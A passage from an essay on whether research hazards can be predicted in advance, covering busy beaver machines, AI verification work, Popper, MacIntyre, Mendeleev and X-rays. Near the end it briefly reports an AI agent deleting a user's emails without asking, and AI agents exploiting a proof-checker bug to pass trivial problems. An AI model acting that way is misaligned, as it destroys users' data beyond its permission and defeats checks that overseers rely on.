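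The deciders failed on 13 machines, or about one in 14 million, and people had to write a separate proof for each. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it begins to repeat itself. At a billion steps a second, a computer would need more than 10^35 years to reach that point. That is too long to discover the machine's eventual behavior by running it step by step, but people have established it with a proof.

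The group checked the whole argument with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. According to the July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, volunteers have since translated the proof into Lean, another proof checker, partly using Anthropic's model Claude.

This is a much higher standard than people used to meet. Before Allen Brady published the value of S(4) in 1983, he examined the last few machines by reading long printouts of their behaviour, and he reported that he was satisfied none of them would stop. A proof in Coq has now confirmed his conclusion.

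People were worse at predicting the research. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Brady solved it twenty years later. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. In 2020, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson correctly conjectured that this was the value, on the grounds that nobody had found a longer run in 30 years.

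### Six states

Nobody knows S(6). Six states allow about 6 × 10^16 rule tables, counted the same way as the 16 trillion for five states and again with many duplicates. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports that on 30 October 2026, 608 machines remained unsettled, or 1,303 if equivalent machines count separately. Even one is enough to keep S(6) unknown because, as Brubaker explains in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, people can't be sure they have found the longest run until they know whether every machine halts.

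The list is shrinking quickly, from 964 machines on 8 September 2026, counting equivalent ones once, to 797 at the end of that month. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of the progress to AI solvers. This suggests that many of the machines were unsettled only because nobody had yet found the right argument, but it doesn't show that the list will ever be empty.

Six-state machines can also halt after extremely long runs. In June 2025, a contributor known as mxdys discovered one that takes more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 means 10^(10^10). This lower bound is a tower of tens whose height is given by a second tower, whose height is given by a third, which is more than eight tens high. Programs with very long runs may be rare, as Calude and Stay argue, but they can be very small, since the rule table of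 a six-state machine contains less than 60 bits of information.

People know that such machines halt because special simulators prove general rules about what a machine does, then use each rule to skip enormous numbers of steps. Running the machines step by step could never show this. Together with Skelet #1, this is strong evidence against assuming that the only way to find out what a program with long and complicated behaviour will eventually do is to run it.

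### Antihydra

The best-known unsettled machine is Antihydra, which the community identified in June 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* shows that its behaviour can be reduced to a repeated calculation on a number that starts at 8 and a counter that starts at 0. Each step adds 2 to the counter if the number is even or subtracts 1 if it is odd, then increases the number by half, rounding down. Antihydra halts if and only if the counter ever reaches −1.

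| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even or odd | even | even | even | odd | even | even | even |
| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

So the machine halts only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

Suppose that even and odd numbers turn up at random, like heads and tails. Let p be the chance that the counter ever gets to one below its present value. Half the time it goes down by one immediately. The other half, it goes up by two and then has to come down by three, which has probability p³, so p = ½ + ½p³. The counter rises on average, so it isn't certain to come down, which rules out the solution p = 1. The only other positive solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A counter at a has to come down by a + 1 to reach −1, so the chance that it ever does is about 0.618^(a+1).

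At the start, this gives Antihydra a 62% chance of halting. After the seven numbers in the table, with the counter at 11, the chance is 0.3%. People have now followed the game for 2^38 rounds, or about 275 billion, and the counter is above 2^37. The chance that it will ever reach −1 now has more than 28 billion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

This is overwhelming evidence but not a proof. The rule determines every number, so the numbers aren't random, and nobody has proved that even and odd ones keep turning up about equally often. The question resembles Kurt Mahler's old unsolved problem about the powers of 3/2. The wiki still listed Antihydra as unsolved at the end of October 2026.

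Antihydra shows how two of the readings of "knowable only by pursuing it" differ. Nobody knows how to guarantee that it never halts, and running it for longer can't help. But an assessor who only needs odds can get good ones from a few rounds of the game. Those rounds are a small part of the work, and they cut the estimated chance of halting from 62% to 0.3%.

BusyBeaverWiki uses the name *Cryptid* for machines like Antihydra, whose halting depends on a generally difficult kind of number problem. Similar arguments give a confident forecast for all but one of the known six-state Cryptids. That one has an estimated 3/5 chance of ending up repeating forever and a 2/5 chance of halting. If those odds are right, a forecaster who uses them can expect a Brier score of 0.48, hardly better than the 0.50 for saying "50%". A few other machines behave chaotically and have no known connection to any studied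 problem.

Nobody designed these machines to be difficult. People found Antihydra while going through all the six-state machines. The programs in the undecidability proofs, by contrast, are built to run their tester and do the opposite of what it predicts, which can make them seem contrived. Wolfram has long argued that very simple rules can produce behaviour that resists analysis, and the busy beaver project supports him on this point.

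Machines with more states can be harder to predict. One 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem the axioms can't be used to prove that it does. Others have tried to do the same with fewer states, and in September 2026 someone announced a 256-state version.

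### Random programs and ordinary software

The busy beaver project examines every small machine and spends most of its effort on the strangest ones. A random sample gives a better idea of what a typical program does. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Short tests caught nearly all of the unsafe ones.

Someone who assigned the 1.6% probability to every program, without reading or running any of them, could expect a Brier score of about 0.03. The short tests improve on that score, so it is possible to give useful odds for random programs.

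Software that people write for a purpose is very different from random code. Tools for analysing such software compete in the International Competition on Software Verification, where they must establish, among other things, whether each C program they are given always terminates. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave 2,328 of these termination tasks to language models, which predicted the answer from reading the code instead of using the tools' specialised methods of analysis.

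With extra computation for each answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have ranked just behind the best specialised tool. Code World Model, which Meta trained to predict what code does when it runs, would have ranked just behind the second-best. The models did worse on longer programs.

The models were much worse at proving their answers. When a program can run forever, the competition requires a *witness*, a description of a never-ending run that others can check. The models often gave the right verdict without a valid witness. For example, suppose a program takes a whole number, keeps subtracting 2, and stops when it reaches exactly 0. It never stops if the number is odd, because it goes from 1 to −1 and keeps decreasing. The answer "it can run forever, for instance starting from 4" gives the right verdict but an invalid witness, because from 4 the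 program stops after two subtractions.

A model's good record on test programs still justifies confidence in its next answer if the next program is similar to those in the test. A valid proof doesn't need that similarity, because anyone can check it against the program in question. An assessor judging an unusual program will therefore learn more from a proof than from a model's record on ordinary ones.

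By autumn 2026, AI models were also producing such proofs for real software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's project with the company Theorem, in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. This kind of work used to be very slow. For example, the proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

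The proofs for one RISC-V chip library show that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing could not establish this, because there are far too many inputs to try one by one.

The 123 libraries are good evidence that people can establish important properties of useful programs in advance, and that doing so is getting much easier. But the people involved had more freedom than someone who must judge whatever code they are given, without changing it. They chose which properties to prove and how large the inputs could be. In some cases Claude found a bug and patched it before proving anything, so the proof was about the repaired program.

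### Certainty, odds and the programs that matter

The evidence on programs gives little support to the strongest readings of undecidability, because somebody can usually judge the particular program at hand. People have settled every five-state machine, most six-state machines and a good deal of practical software. Nobody has yet judged the few hundred remaining six-state machines, but the list is shrinking fast enough to give reason to doubt that they are all beyond judgement. Whether a machine is beyond judgement or just not judged yet may not matter to someone who needs an answer soon.

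The evidence is even stronger against the claim that nobody can give useful odds. Antihydra is about the hardest case known among small machines, yet people can predict its outcome with almost complete confidence. The best remaining example for the claim is the machine with an estimated 3/5 chance of running forever, and even that estimate is defensible.

These successes may not carry over to dangerous programs. A test's failure rate applies to programs from the same source as the ones tested, and dangerous programs may come from a different source.

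Most random programs are junk, and the unsafe ones tend to do something unsafe early in their run because nothing in their construction delays it. A malicious programmer can write a program that works normally until a certain date and then deletes every file, and can hide the date from anyone who reads the code. A random generator would hardly ever produce such a program. If the programmer also knows which tester the program has to pass, they can keep changing it until it passes, which makes the tester's average failure rate almost irrelevant.

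Ordinary software is unrepresentative for the opposite reason. Programmers generally want their loops to end and their colleagues to understand the code, so they avoid the sort of behaviour that makes Antihydra difficult. A program found by automatic search, and kept only because it performed well, was not shaped by those preferences. It might still be easy to analyse, but how well tools and models have done on hand-written C programs is weak evidence either way. A short test of the program itself may be informative only if the harm would show up early.

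Whether a program can be proved safe also depends on the kind of danger. A memory error has a precise definition, so Claude and Theorem could state exactly what they were proving. For many harms, nobody has written such a definition, and a proof that a program never crashes does not establish that its correct output is safe to use. For example, a program that designs molecules could be free of memory errors and still output a recipe for a poison.

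## Philosophical arguments that a discovery cannot be predicted without making it

Some philosophical arguments that discoveries are unpredictable do not compare research to a program. The two best known come from Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, and Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher who built on Popper's work. Popper's argument depends on who makes the prediction, and MacIntyre's depends on what the prediction has to contain.

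### Popper on the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, Popper attacked theories that claim to predict the course of human history from its laws or patterns. Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism is one example. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out Popper's two premises:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
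2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.

Popper concludes that nobody can predict the future course of history, and that historicism therefore fails. McDonough illustrates this with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not take account of what people would later learn about producing food.

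Popper's argument applies to historical developments only so far as new knowledge may influence them, so it leaves room for other social predictions. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, quotes his preface, where he still allows economists to predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper's short defence of it is that if knowledge grows, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. This defence also rules out less than it seems to, because we can predict a result confidently before we know it. A doctor who sends off a blood sample today will know the result only tomorrow, but she may already be 95% sure what it will be.

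### Why no predictor can foresee all its own results

In his longer defence, Popper argues that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict all its own future results. He developed the argument in a 1950 paper, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, and in *The Open Universe* (1982). According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper's predictor knows all the laws of physics and can do any relevant calculation, but it is a physical object and part of the world it tries to predict.

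Suppose that at nine o'clock such a machine sets out to predict what it will print at noon. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. The machine needs an exact description of its own present state, because that state helps determine what it will do.
2. Recording the description changes the state, so the description is out of date. Correcting it changes the state again.
3. Suppose an engineer gets round this with a description that already allows for its own presence in the machine. The machine must then work out everything it will do before noon, including the calculation it is now doing.
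4. Calculation takes time. A machine that follows its own future step by step is like a second, identical machine that starts the same job at the same moment, and the second machine can't finish first.
5. The answer therefore arrives at noon or later, when it is too late to be a prediction.

Steps 2 and 3 involve self-reference, and step 4 involves the time needed to compute. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* has a similar problem. He takes a year to write about the first day of his life, so the longer he writes, the further behind he gets.

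Step 4 doesn't hold for every result. A machine with a fixed instruction to print "lunch" at noon can correctly predict at nine that it will do so. But Popper's claim is that no machine can predict all of its own results, and a simpler argument shows this. A prediction is itself one of the machine's results, so to predict its first result, the machine would need to have already produced an earlier one, which is impossible.

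This simpler proof also shows that the claim rules out little. A machine could begin by printing "I will print 1 every hour from now on" and then do so, correctly predicting every result except its first.

The 1950 paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Popper considers a particular question about the consistency of the information a machine will have tomorrow. He infers that the machine can't predict today whether it will be able to answer that question tomorrow. But an engineer could build the machine to return an error message to any question of that kind, and then the machine could easily predict its response.

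McDonough traces Popper's confidence in the second premise to his indeterminism, the view that the world is less like a clock than like a cloud, which changes shape unpredictably. Indeterminism is a separate reason for doubting long-range forecasts, because the argument about self-prediction applies even to a deterministic machine.

Popper extended his argument from machines to history by treating a whole society as one large predictor made of many smaller ones. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) gives his thesis as the claim that nobody can "completely predict" how knowledge will grow "from within the world". Since this rules out only complete prediction, a society may still foresee many of its discoveries, and it does not follow from the proof that the dangerous ones will be among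 those it misses.

### Predicting from outside

An obvious reply to the words "from within" is that somebody else could make the prediction. Takács describes a device with a red lamp and a blue lamp, one of which will light at noon. A predictor that knows everything about the device must forecast which one by pressing a red or blue button at 11:59. The device detects the choice and lights the other lamp, so the forecast is always wrong.

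Suppose an onlooker knows that the predictor will press blue. She writes "red" on a slip of paper, keeps it in her pocket, and is right. Takács reports that the philosophers Rummens and Cuypers defend a version of this reply, in which the onlooker is outside the physical universe and so can't affect the device. But an onlooker in the next room wouldn't affect this device either.

Another philosopher, Victor Gijsbers, objects that keeping the forecast secret may not be enough. If the device can carry out the onlooker's calculation itself, it can work out what she wrote and light the other lamp. The halting proof uses the same construction, except that a program halts or loops instead of lighting a lamp. But the device must be able to do everything the onlooker does, which a simple circuit that only detects a button can't.

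Takács goes too far in concluding from Gijsbers's argument that no deterministic system can be predicted. A predictor that fails on one system may still succeed on many others, just as a checker that fails on one program may still work on many others. Takács also grants elsewhere that a prediction about a completely independent agent may be correct.

Takács's main example is a man called Peter, who reads a prediction of his decision on a screen. Reading it changes his brain, so the prediction no longer accounts for everything in his brain. But a changed brain can still make the same decision. If the screen shows that Peter will have his usual coffee, he may well have it.

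The things researchers study usually can't respond to forecasts. Whether a compound is poisonous, for example, doesn't depend on what a safety committee wrote about it. But the people involved do respond. In McDonough's example from politics, capitalists could read Marx's account of capitalism's weaknesses and correct them, which made the revolution he predicted less likely.

A forecast of a hazard can be self-defeating in the same way. If an inspector predicts that a laboratory will leak, the staff may install better filters and prevent the leak. Her prediction would then be false, but it would still have been worth making. She could have avoided the error by predicting that the laboratory would leak if the staff changed nothing.

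The philosopher of science Peter Urbach concluded in his 1978 paper *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* that none is. One weakness in the argument from knowledge is that a forecast about history need not describe the discoveries that will make it come true. In 1900, someone could have predicted that fewer children would die of infections, because medicine was improving, without having any idea of penicillin. The trend might not have continued, but it was logically possible to make the prediction.

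Popper's first premise is also somewhat problematic. It is a generalisation about what drives history, and he has to assume that it will remain true, which is itself a modest form of historicism.

### MacIntyre's wheel

MacIntyre's version applies even when the predictor expects someone else to make the discovery. In chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981), he imagines a conversation in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first person struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody else will.

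MacIntyre argues that no one can predict an invention or discovery that consists essentially in working out a radically new concept. Predicting it requires working out the concept now, so the discovery is no longer in the future. The same is true for an outsider, because a visitor from another tribe who described the wheel for the first time would have invented it.

The argument works only if the prediction contains the full design and anyone who has the full design has already made the discovery. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, relies on much the same assumptions when he argues that anyone able to predict a discovery in detail could also make it ahead of time.

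The philosopher Rescher argues that people today can't foresee even the questions that later scientists will ask, let alone the answers, because they lack the necessary concepts. Newton could not have predicted quantum mechanics, and could not even have understood it without learning the physics in between. The ancient Greeks were familiar with swords but did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, because they had no concept of either.

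### Predicting what something does without knowing how it works

Rescher allows that people can sometimes predict that scientists will solve a problem, though not how. He compares this to guessing the height of a tree, where a vaguer estimate is safer but less informative. Someone might estimate the height at about 25 feet, be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet, and be completely certain that it is between an inch and 100 yards.

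People in the Stone Age could have made the same trade:

| Forecast | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody will find an easier way to move heavy stones | Sledges, rollers, wheels, tame oxen and much else |
| Somebody will put things that turn under the load | Rollers or wheels |
| Somebody will join a round rim to a hub that turns on an axle | Only details, because the forecaster has now invented the wheel |

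The forecast in the top row predicts the invention's *function*, or what it will do, while the one in the bottom row gives its *design*, or how it will do it. MacIntyre's argument applies only to the design. He could rightly reply that nobody who made the top forecast had predicted the wheel. But if the villagers were worried that their neighbours would bring up a heavy battering ram, that forecast would have been enough to make them think about strengthening the gate.

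MacIntyre also assumes that a full description completes the discovery, which holds better for some things than for others. Someone who writes out a complete proof of a theorem has proved it, but someone who correctly describes an unknown chemical element still has to find a sample of it.

In 1871, the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev published detailed forecasts for several undiscovered elements. He had arranged the known elements by atomic weight in a table, with similar elements in the same column, and left gaps where no known element fitted. One gap was below aluminium, so he called the missing element eka-aluminium.

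The periodic table let Mendeleev estimate a missing element's properties from those of its neighbours. For example, there were two gaps between zinc, with an atomic weight of about 65, and arsenic, at about 75. Spacing two elements evenly between them gives roughly 68 and 72, the values he published. Aluminium forms an oxide with two atoms of metal for every three of oxygen, so he expected the missing element below it to do the same.

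The French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found the element in 1875 and called it gallium.

| Property | Mendeleev's forecast | Gallium as measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic weight | About 68 | 69.7 |
| Density (grams per cubic centimetre) | About 6 | 5.9 |
| Melting point | Low | 29.8 °C |
| Atoms in the oxide | 2 of metal, 3 of oxygen | 2 of metal, 3 of oxygen |
| Method of discovery | Probably from the light it gives off | From the light it gives off |

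Lecoq de Boisbaudran at first measured gallium's density as only 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer one gave about 5.9. Mendeleev had therefore described gallium well enough to correct its discoverer's measurement without ever having had a sample. This is a clear counterexample to Rescher's claim that people who could predict a discovery in detail could also make it.

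MacIntyre limited his argument to radically new concepts, so Mendeleev's prediction of a missing element is not a counterexample. Mendeleev already had the concept of an element and a table with a labelled gap. He couldn't explain why the elements' properties repeated, because nobody had yet discovered the electron, but he didn't need that explanation to make the prediction.

Mendeleev's periodic table did not help predict elements for which it had no gap. In 1894, Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced the discovery of argon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and didn't belong in any of the existing columns. Mendeleev suspected at first that it was a form of nitrogen. Chemists eventually had to add a column for argon and similar gases. Rescher contrasts progress that is like filling in a crossword with progress that changes the framework. The discovery of gallium was the first kind,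 because it filled a gap in Mendeleev's table, and the discovery of argon was the second.

### Hazards that people can name

The difference between an invention's function and its design matters for hazards because harm is part of what an invention does. A person can often describe what a dangerous invention would do, and even prepare for it, without knowing how to build it.

When the chemist Frederick Soddy speculated about atomic bombs, the physicist Robert Millikan answered that it was "highly improbable" that there was much subatomic energy to tap. Rescher uses Millikan's mistake to show how badly even experts forecast science. But the exchange also shows that two scientists could name the hazard and disagree about whether the energy was available, even though neither had a design for a bomb and nuclear fission, the process that made the bomb possible, would not be discovered for years.

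An assessor who can name a hazard still has to work out how likely it is and which research would lead to it. Soddy's speculation about atomic bombs answered neither question. In 1932, James Chadwick discovered the neutron, which later turned out to split uranium atoms. An assessor who was asked beforehand whether Chadwick's experiments were dangerous could have known about Soddy's bombs and still had no particular reason to connect them with this work.

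So people can forecast a function, and know what to fear, without knowing which research direction leads to it. To know that, they need at least part of the design, though perhaps not all of it. The villagers could have guessed that things that turn would help to move a ram before they knew about hubs and axles.

### Hazards that need a new concept

Other hazards are harder even to name beforehand. In 1890, many physicists were passing electric currents through glass tubes that contained very little gas. An assessor could have warned them about electric shocks and broken glass. In late 1895, Wilhelm Röntgen was experimenting with such a tube when he discovered X-rays, which pass through flesh. Within months, people who worked with them were reporting burned skin and hair loss.

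Nobody could have listed X-ray burns as a hazard in 1890, because doing so required the idea of an invisible ray that comes from a discharge tube and damages the body as it passes through. MacIntyre's argument applies well to this case. Anyone who came up with that idea would have supplied the concept needed to name the hazard, though they would not have proved that the rays existed.

This was also a side effect of research with another purpose, which Rescher considers typical of major breakthroughs. His example is Louis Pasteur, who was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture. They fell ill but recovered, and a later dose strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken didn't harm them. Pasteur then began to study this protective effect. Harmful discoveries can also be unplanned, so an assessor who considers only a project's stated aim will miss some of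 them.

The assessor can't describe how a hazard of this kind works, design a test for its mechanism, or give it a probability of its own. The most the assessor can list is "something we haven't thought of". This supports the third reading of "knowable only by pursuing it", that nobody can judge this particular direction beforehand, at least with respect to the unnamed hazard.

The fourth reading, that nobody can give useful odds, needs further argument, because an assessor might try to estimate the chance of a hazard without saying what it is. Rescher would be sceptical of such an estimate. He points out that people can estimate how much gold remains undiscovered because they know the size of the Earth, but they have no similar way to measure undiscovered knowledge.

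An assessor doesn't need to know that total, however. She could look at a hundred earlier lines of research and count how many produced a serious harm that nobody had the concepts to foresee. If two did, 2% would be a reasonable starting estimate for the next similar line. But the newer the concepts that a research direction might produce, the harder it is to find similar past cases, and the less useful the count is.

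People can also detect a harm before they have the concept that explains it. They knew what burns were long before they knew about X-rays, and they can follow a rule such as "stop if anyone in the room gets hurt" without knowing any physics. In 1896, the engineer Elihu Thomson deliberately exposed one of his little fingers to an X-ray tube for half an hour a day over several days, until it became swollen and blistered. He had to do some of the research to learn of this harm, but he needed to expose only one finger.

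The concept needed to recognise a danger may also come from outside the dangerous line of research, and nothing in MacIntyre's argument rules this out. In 1927, Hermann Muller reported that X-rays cause inherited mutations in fruit flies. Doctors therefore had a reason to worry about the future children of patients they X-rayed, without waiting to see whether those children were harmed.

These ways of limiting the damage work best when the harm appears early and on a small scale. X-rays caused burns within days or weeks, but the cancers could take years to appear, and by then many more people had been exposed. An assessor in 1890 could not have named these cancers as a risk, and a rule to stop when somebody got hurt would have caught them far too late. MacIntyre's argument is strongest for hazards like these, which depend on a new concept and give no early sign.

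## Whether the limits on programs carry over to research

Popper and MacIntyre argued about discovery directly. Anyone who cites Turing or Wolfram to show that nobody can know a hazard in advance is relying on an analogy between research and programs. The analogy needs more premises than people usually state:

1. A research direction is a computation.
2. It belongs to a class of computations that has no general predictor, or no shortcut.
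3. Whatever limits prediction for the class also limits it for this direction.
4. Judging the hazard requires knowing the exact outcome.
5. The only way to go through the steps is to do the research.
6. Therefore, people can learn this direction's hazard only by pursuing it.

People who argue this way tend to state the first two premises and then the conclusion, which doesn't follow without the rest.

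### Works that go part of the way

*From AGI to ASI* comes close to this reasoning when it says that the only way to judge some approximate solutions may be "to find them and run them". Its example is data compression. Programs below a certain length can only approximate a given file. There is no general way to calculate how good the best approximation from programs of each length will be, so one would have to run the programs, starting with the shortest.

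That limit applies only to methods that must work for every possible file. A photographer knows before saving a picture that a standard format will make it about ten times smaller with little visible loss. The survey also concludes that its argument does "not quite" make the capabilities of a superintelligence fundamentally unpredictable.

Duraisamy agrees with Wolfram that irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, but adds that in most cases these pockets "cannot be deduced a priori" and scientists have to find them by experiment.

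Uricchio and Scagliola are more cautious, and adopt irreducibility only as a "methodological hypothesis". They argue that if some social changes have no reliable predictive shortcut, regulators who depend entirely on prediction are in a weak position and should also learn from controlled trials of different rules. This advice is easy to accept, but it hardly depends on irreducibility, since it would also be sound if forecasts failed because of poor data.

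### What the assessor has to work with

If a Turing machine can simulate every physical process, then research is a computation, because laboratories and the people in them are physical. Every other physical process is a computation in the same sense. The "program" of a research direction would then consist of the laws of physics and the exact state of everything involved. Nobody has the text of that program, so someone assessing a research proposal lacks the complete program that the checker receives in the undecidability proofs.

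*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes *empirical* uncertainty, which comes from missing information, from *logical* uncertainty, which comes from consequences that nobody has worked out. Thinking alone can settle whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, but not how an unseen coin toss landed.

A rough way to tell computational limits from missing knowledge is to ask whether an infinitely fast computer would help. It would immediately give the state of any cell in Rule 30, but it would not have helped anyone before 1831 who wanted to know whether a moving magnet produces an electric current. Duraisamy uses the magnet example, pointing out that Michael Faraday discovered the effect by experiment and couldn't have deduced it from Maxwell's equations, which did not exist yet. This is a good argument for experiments, but it doesn't support the claim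 that they are necessary because of irreducibility, since Faraday's contemporaries didn't have the rule to compute from.

Most experimental science depends on measurements that a faster computer cannot replace. Sornette complains that people often invoke complexity "to justify our ignorance", and the complaint is fair when we are ignorant because we have not made the measurements.

Missing data can limit a forecast even when scientists know the rules perfectly. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula for how far ahead anyone can predict a chaotic system:

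T = (1/λ) × log(δ/Cε)

Here ε is the error in the first measurement, δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, λ is the rate at which errors grow, and C is a constant. Suppose that C is 1, errors double every two days, and ε is a thousandth of δ. The error reaches δ after about ten doublings, so the forecast is good for about 20 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 20 more days, and an infinitely fast computer would not extend the forecast at all.

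So the first premise is true only in a sense that gives the assessor no program to analyse. There are limits on predicting the results of experiments, some of them severe, but most have causes other than the ones Turing and Wolfram described.

### One direction and the class it belongs to

The second premise is partly true. The proof that no program can detect every harmful program also works for research proposals of this form:

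*Run program M on input w. If it ever stops, take the virus out of the freezer and release it.*

Undecidability carries over from programs to research, at least if projects may run forever, in the sense that no single method correctly judges all possible research directions.

But an ethics committee would read the second sentence of such a proposal and refuse it, and at worst a pointless project would not be done. As with programs, the proof doesn't identify a case that no judge can decide, so it doesn't support the third premise, which applies the limit to a particular direction.

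The no-shortcut version of the argument has the same gap. *From AGI to ASI* lists complexity theory among the fundamental limits on a superintelligence, but notes that these limits often describe the worst case. Provably perfect play in chess, for example, would require an exhaustive search that no computer could finish, yet chess programs play extremely well with a tiny fraction of that work. The survey adds that, even with its list of limits, it is hard to predict whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular thing, such as curing ageing. The limits therefore don't show that a dangerous capability is out of reach, or support opponents of assessment who claim that its danger is unknowable.

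### Mathematics and program search

The analogy works much better for research in which only the computation remains to be done. A mathematician who wants to know whether a statement follows from certain axioms has all the rules and data, and needs only to search for a proof, which a computer can do. If the statement has no proof and no disproof, the search may never end.

Program search fits even better, because the research direction is itself a program. *From AGI to ASI* cites AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to computer code and automatic tests select the most successful versions. AlphaEvolve has found faster ways to multiply matrices. Someone with its complete code and an infinitely fast computer could learn everything it would ever find.

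*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses the most ambitious form of this idea, a search that keeps producing new things with no fixed end point. Such a search might design new learning algorithms, or even a general artificial intelligence. The paper asks whether people can predictably control the creativity of such systems. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) is more pessimistic. It calls these systems "inherently unpredictable" because their purpose is to generate novelty, and infers that it is hard to tell at the start whether their later products will be safe.

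The no-shortcut reading is most plausible here, although nobody has proved it for any particular search. But we can know a good deal about a search's next product without being able to name it. A search that can output only computer chip layouts may surprise every engineer who sees them, but it will never output the recipe for a nerve agent. The worry is much more serious for a search that can write any program and run it on a computer with internet access.

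*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* includes the case of an AI agent called OpenClaw, which began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and the software that condensed the memory dropped an instruction to ask first. The user could not stop it remotely. Nobody had foreseen the failure, but a test with a full memory and a dummy inbox might well have revealed it, so the case is weak evidence that such behavior is unpredictable in principle.

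Program search is also the easiest kind of research to carry out in isolation, because its products are files. Even in isolation, though, people will discover a hazard only if they look for it. *From AGI to ASI* describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. The checker did not flag the trick, because its designers had not anticipated it.

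### Bounds on harm

The fourth premise, that judging a hazard takes an exact forecast, fails whenever someone can put a limit on the harm. In an elementary cellular automaton, for example, a change can spread by at most one cell per update. If somebody alters one cell of Rule 30, predicting the pattern 300 updates later may take a great deal of computing, but a cell 301 places away will certainly be the same as it would have been without the change.

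Chemists use a similar argument when they make a new explosive. They may not know how easily it will go off, but they know that chemical explosives release only a few kilojoules per gram. Ten milligrams can therefore release at most about 100 joules, the energy of a one-kilogram weight after a ten-metre fall, and a blast shield can stop that.

The bound on the explosive depends on two facts. The danger is chemical, and the amount can't grow. If a hazard involves a process that nobody has thought of, the calculation may leave it out, and if the product can copy itself, the starting quantity doesn't limit the harm. Ten milligrams of a virus is an enormous amount. (Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse rules give another way to judge a hazard without the detail, provided the hazard survives the averaging.)

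### Small trials

The fifth premise is that nobody can go through the steps without doing the research. This is false for a known program, because someone can run a copy in isolation. When research depends on unknown facts about the world, people usually have to do something in the world, but they can often start with a small part of the work.

How much a small trial reveals depends on how rare the harm is. If a new drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case in a trial of 3,000 patients is 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or about 26%. If there are no cases among n patients, a statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 patients, this limit is one in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, up to about 1,000 deaths would be consistent with the trial.

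For some hazards, a small trial is also no safer than the full project. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a few mutations would let an animal virus spread between people. If it makes the mutations in a sealed room and the answer is yes, it now has the virus and the recipe. Even if the room contains the virus, the recipe can spread once somebody publishes it. The claim that people can learn of a hazard only by pursuing the research is strongest in cases like this, where getting the answer by experiment creates the hazard.

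Even so, the claim applies only to knowing the answer with certainty. The laboratory proposed the experiment because it had a reason to suspect these particular mutations, and an assessor can use the same reason to estimate the danger.

### Ways in which research is less predictable than a program

So far the comparison has mostly made research look easier to judge than the theorems suggest. In three respects it is harder.

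In the halting problem, the program's text is fixed before the first step, whereas a research plan can change as the work proceeds. If the first experiment gives an odd result, the researchers may drop the plan and study that result instead, perhaps with an instrument that didn't exist when they began. *From AGI to ASI* calls it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts in AI, such as entirely new architectures. It says these shifts are expected to come when researchers hit the limits of their present methods, which means that nobody has yet written down the work that would lead to them.

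The course of research also depends on people's choices, and people react to one another and to the rules. Uricchio and Scagliola write that "a rule acts upon a system that reacts". They consider a purchasing rule that requires suppliers of quantum technology to diversify their sources. The rule's effects can vary with circumstances, depending on how companies respond. An assessor who predicts what a laboratory will find if it continues also has to predict whether a funding cut or a rival's success will make it change course.

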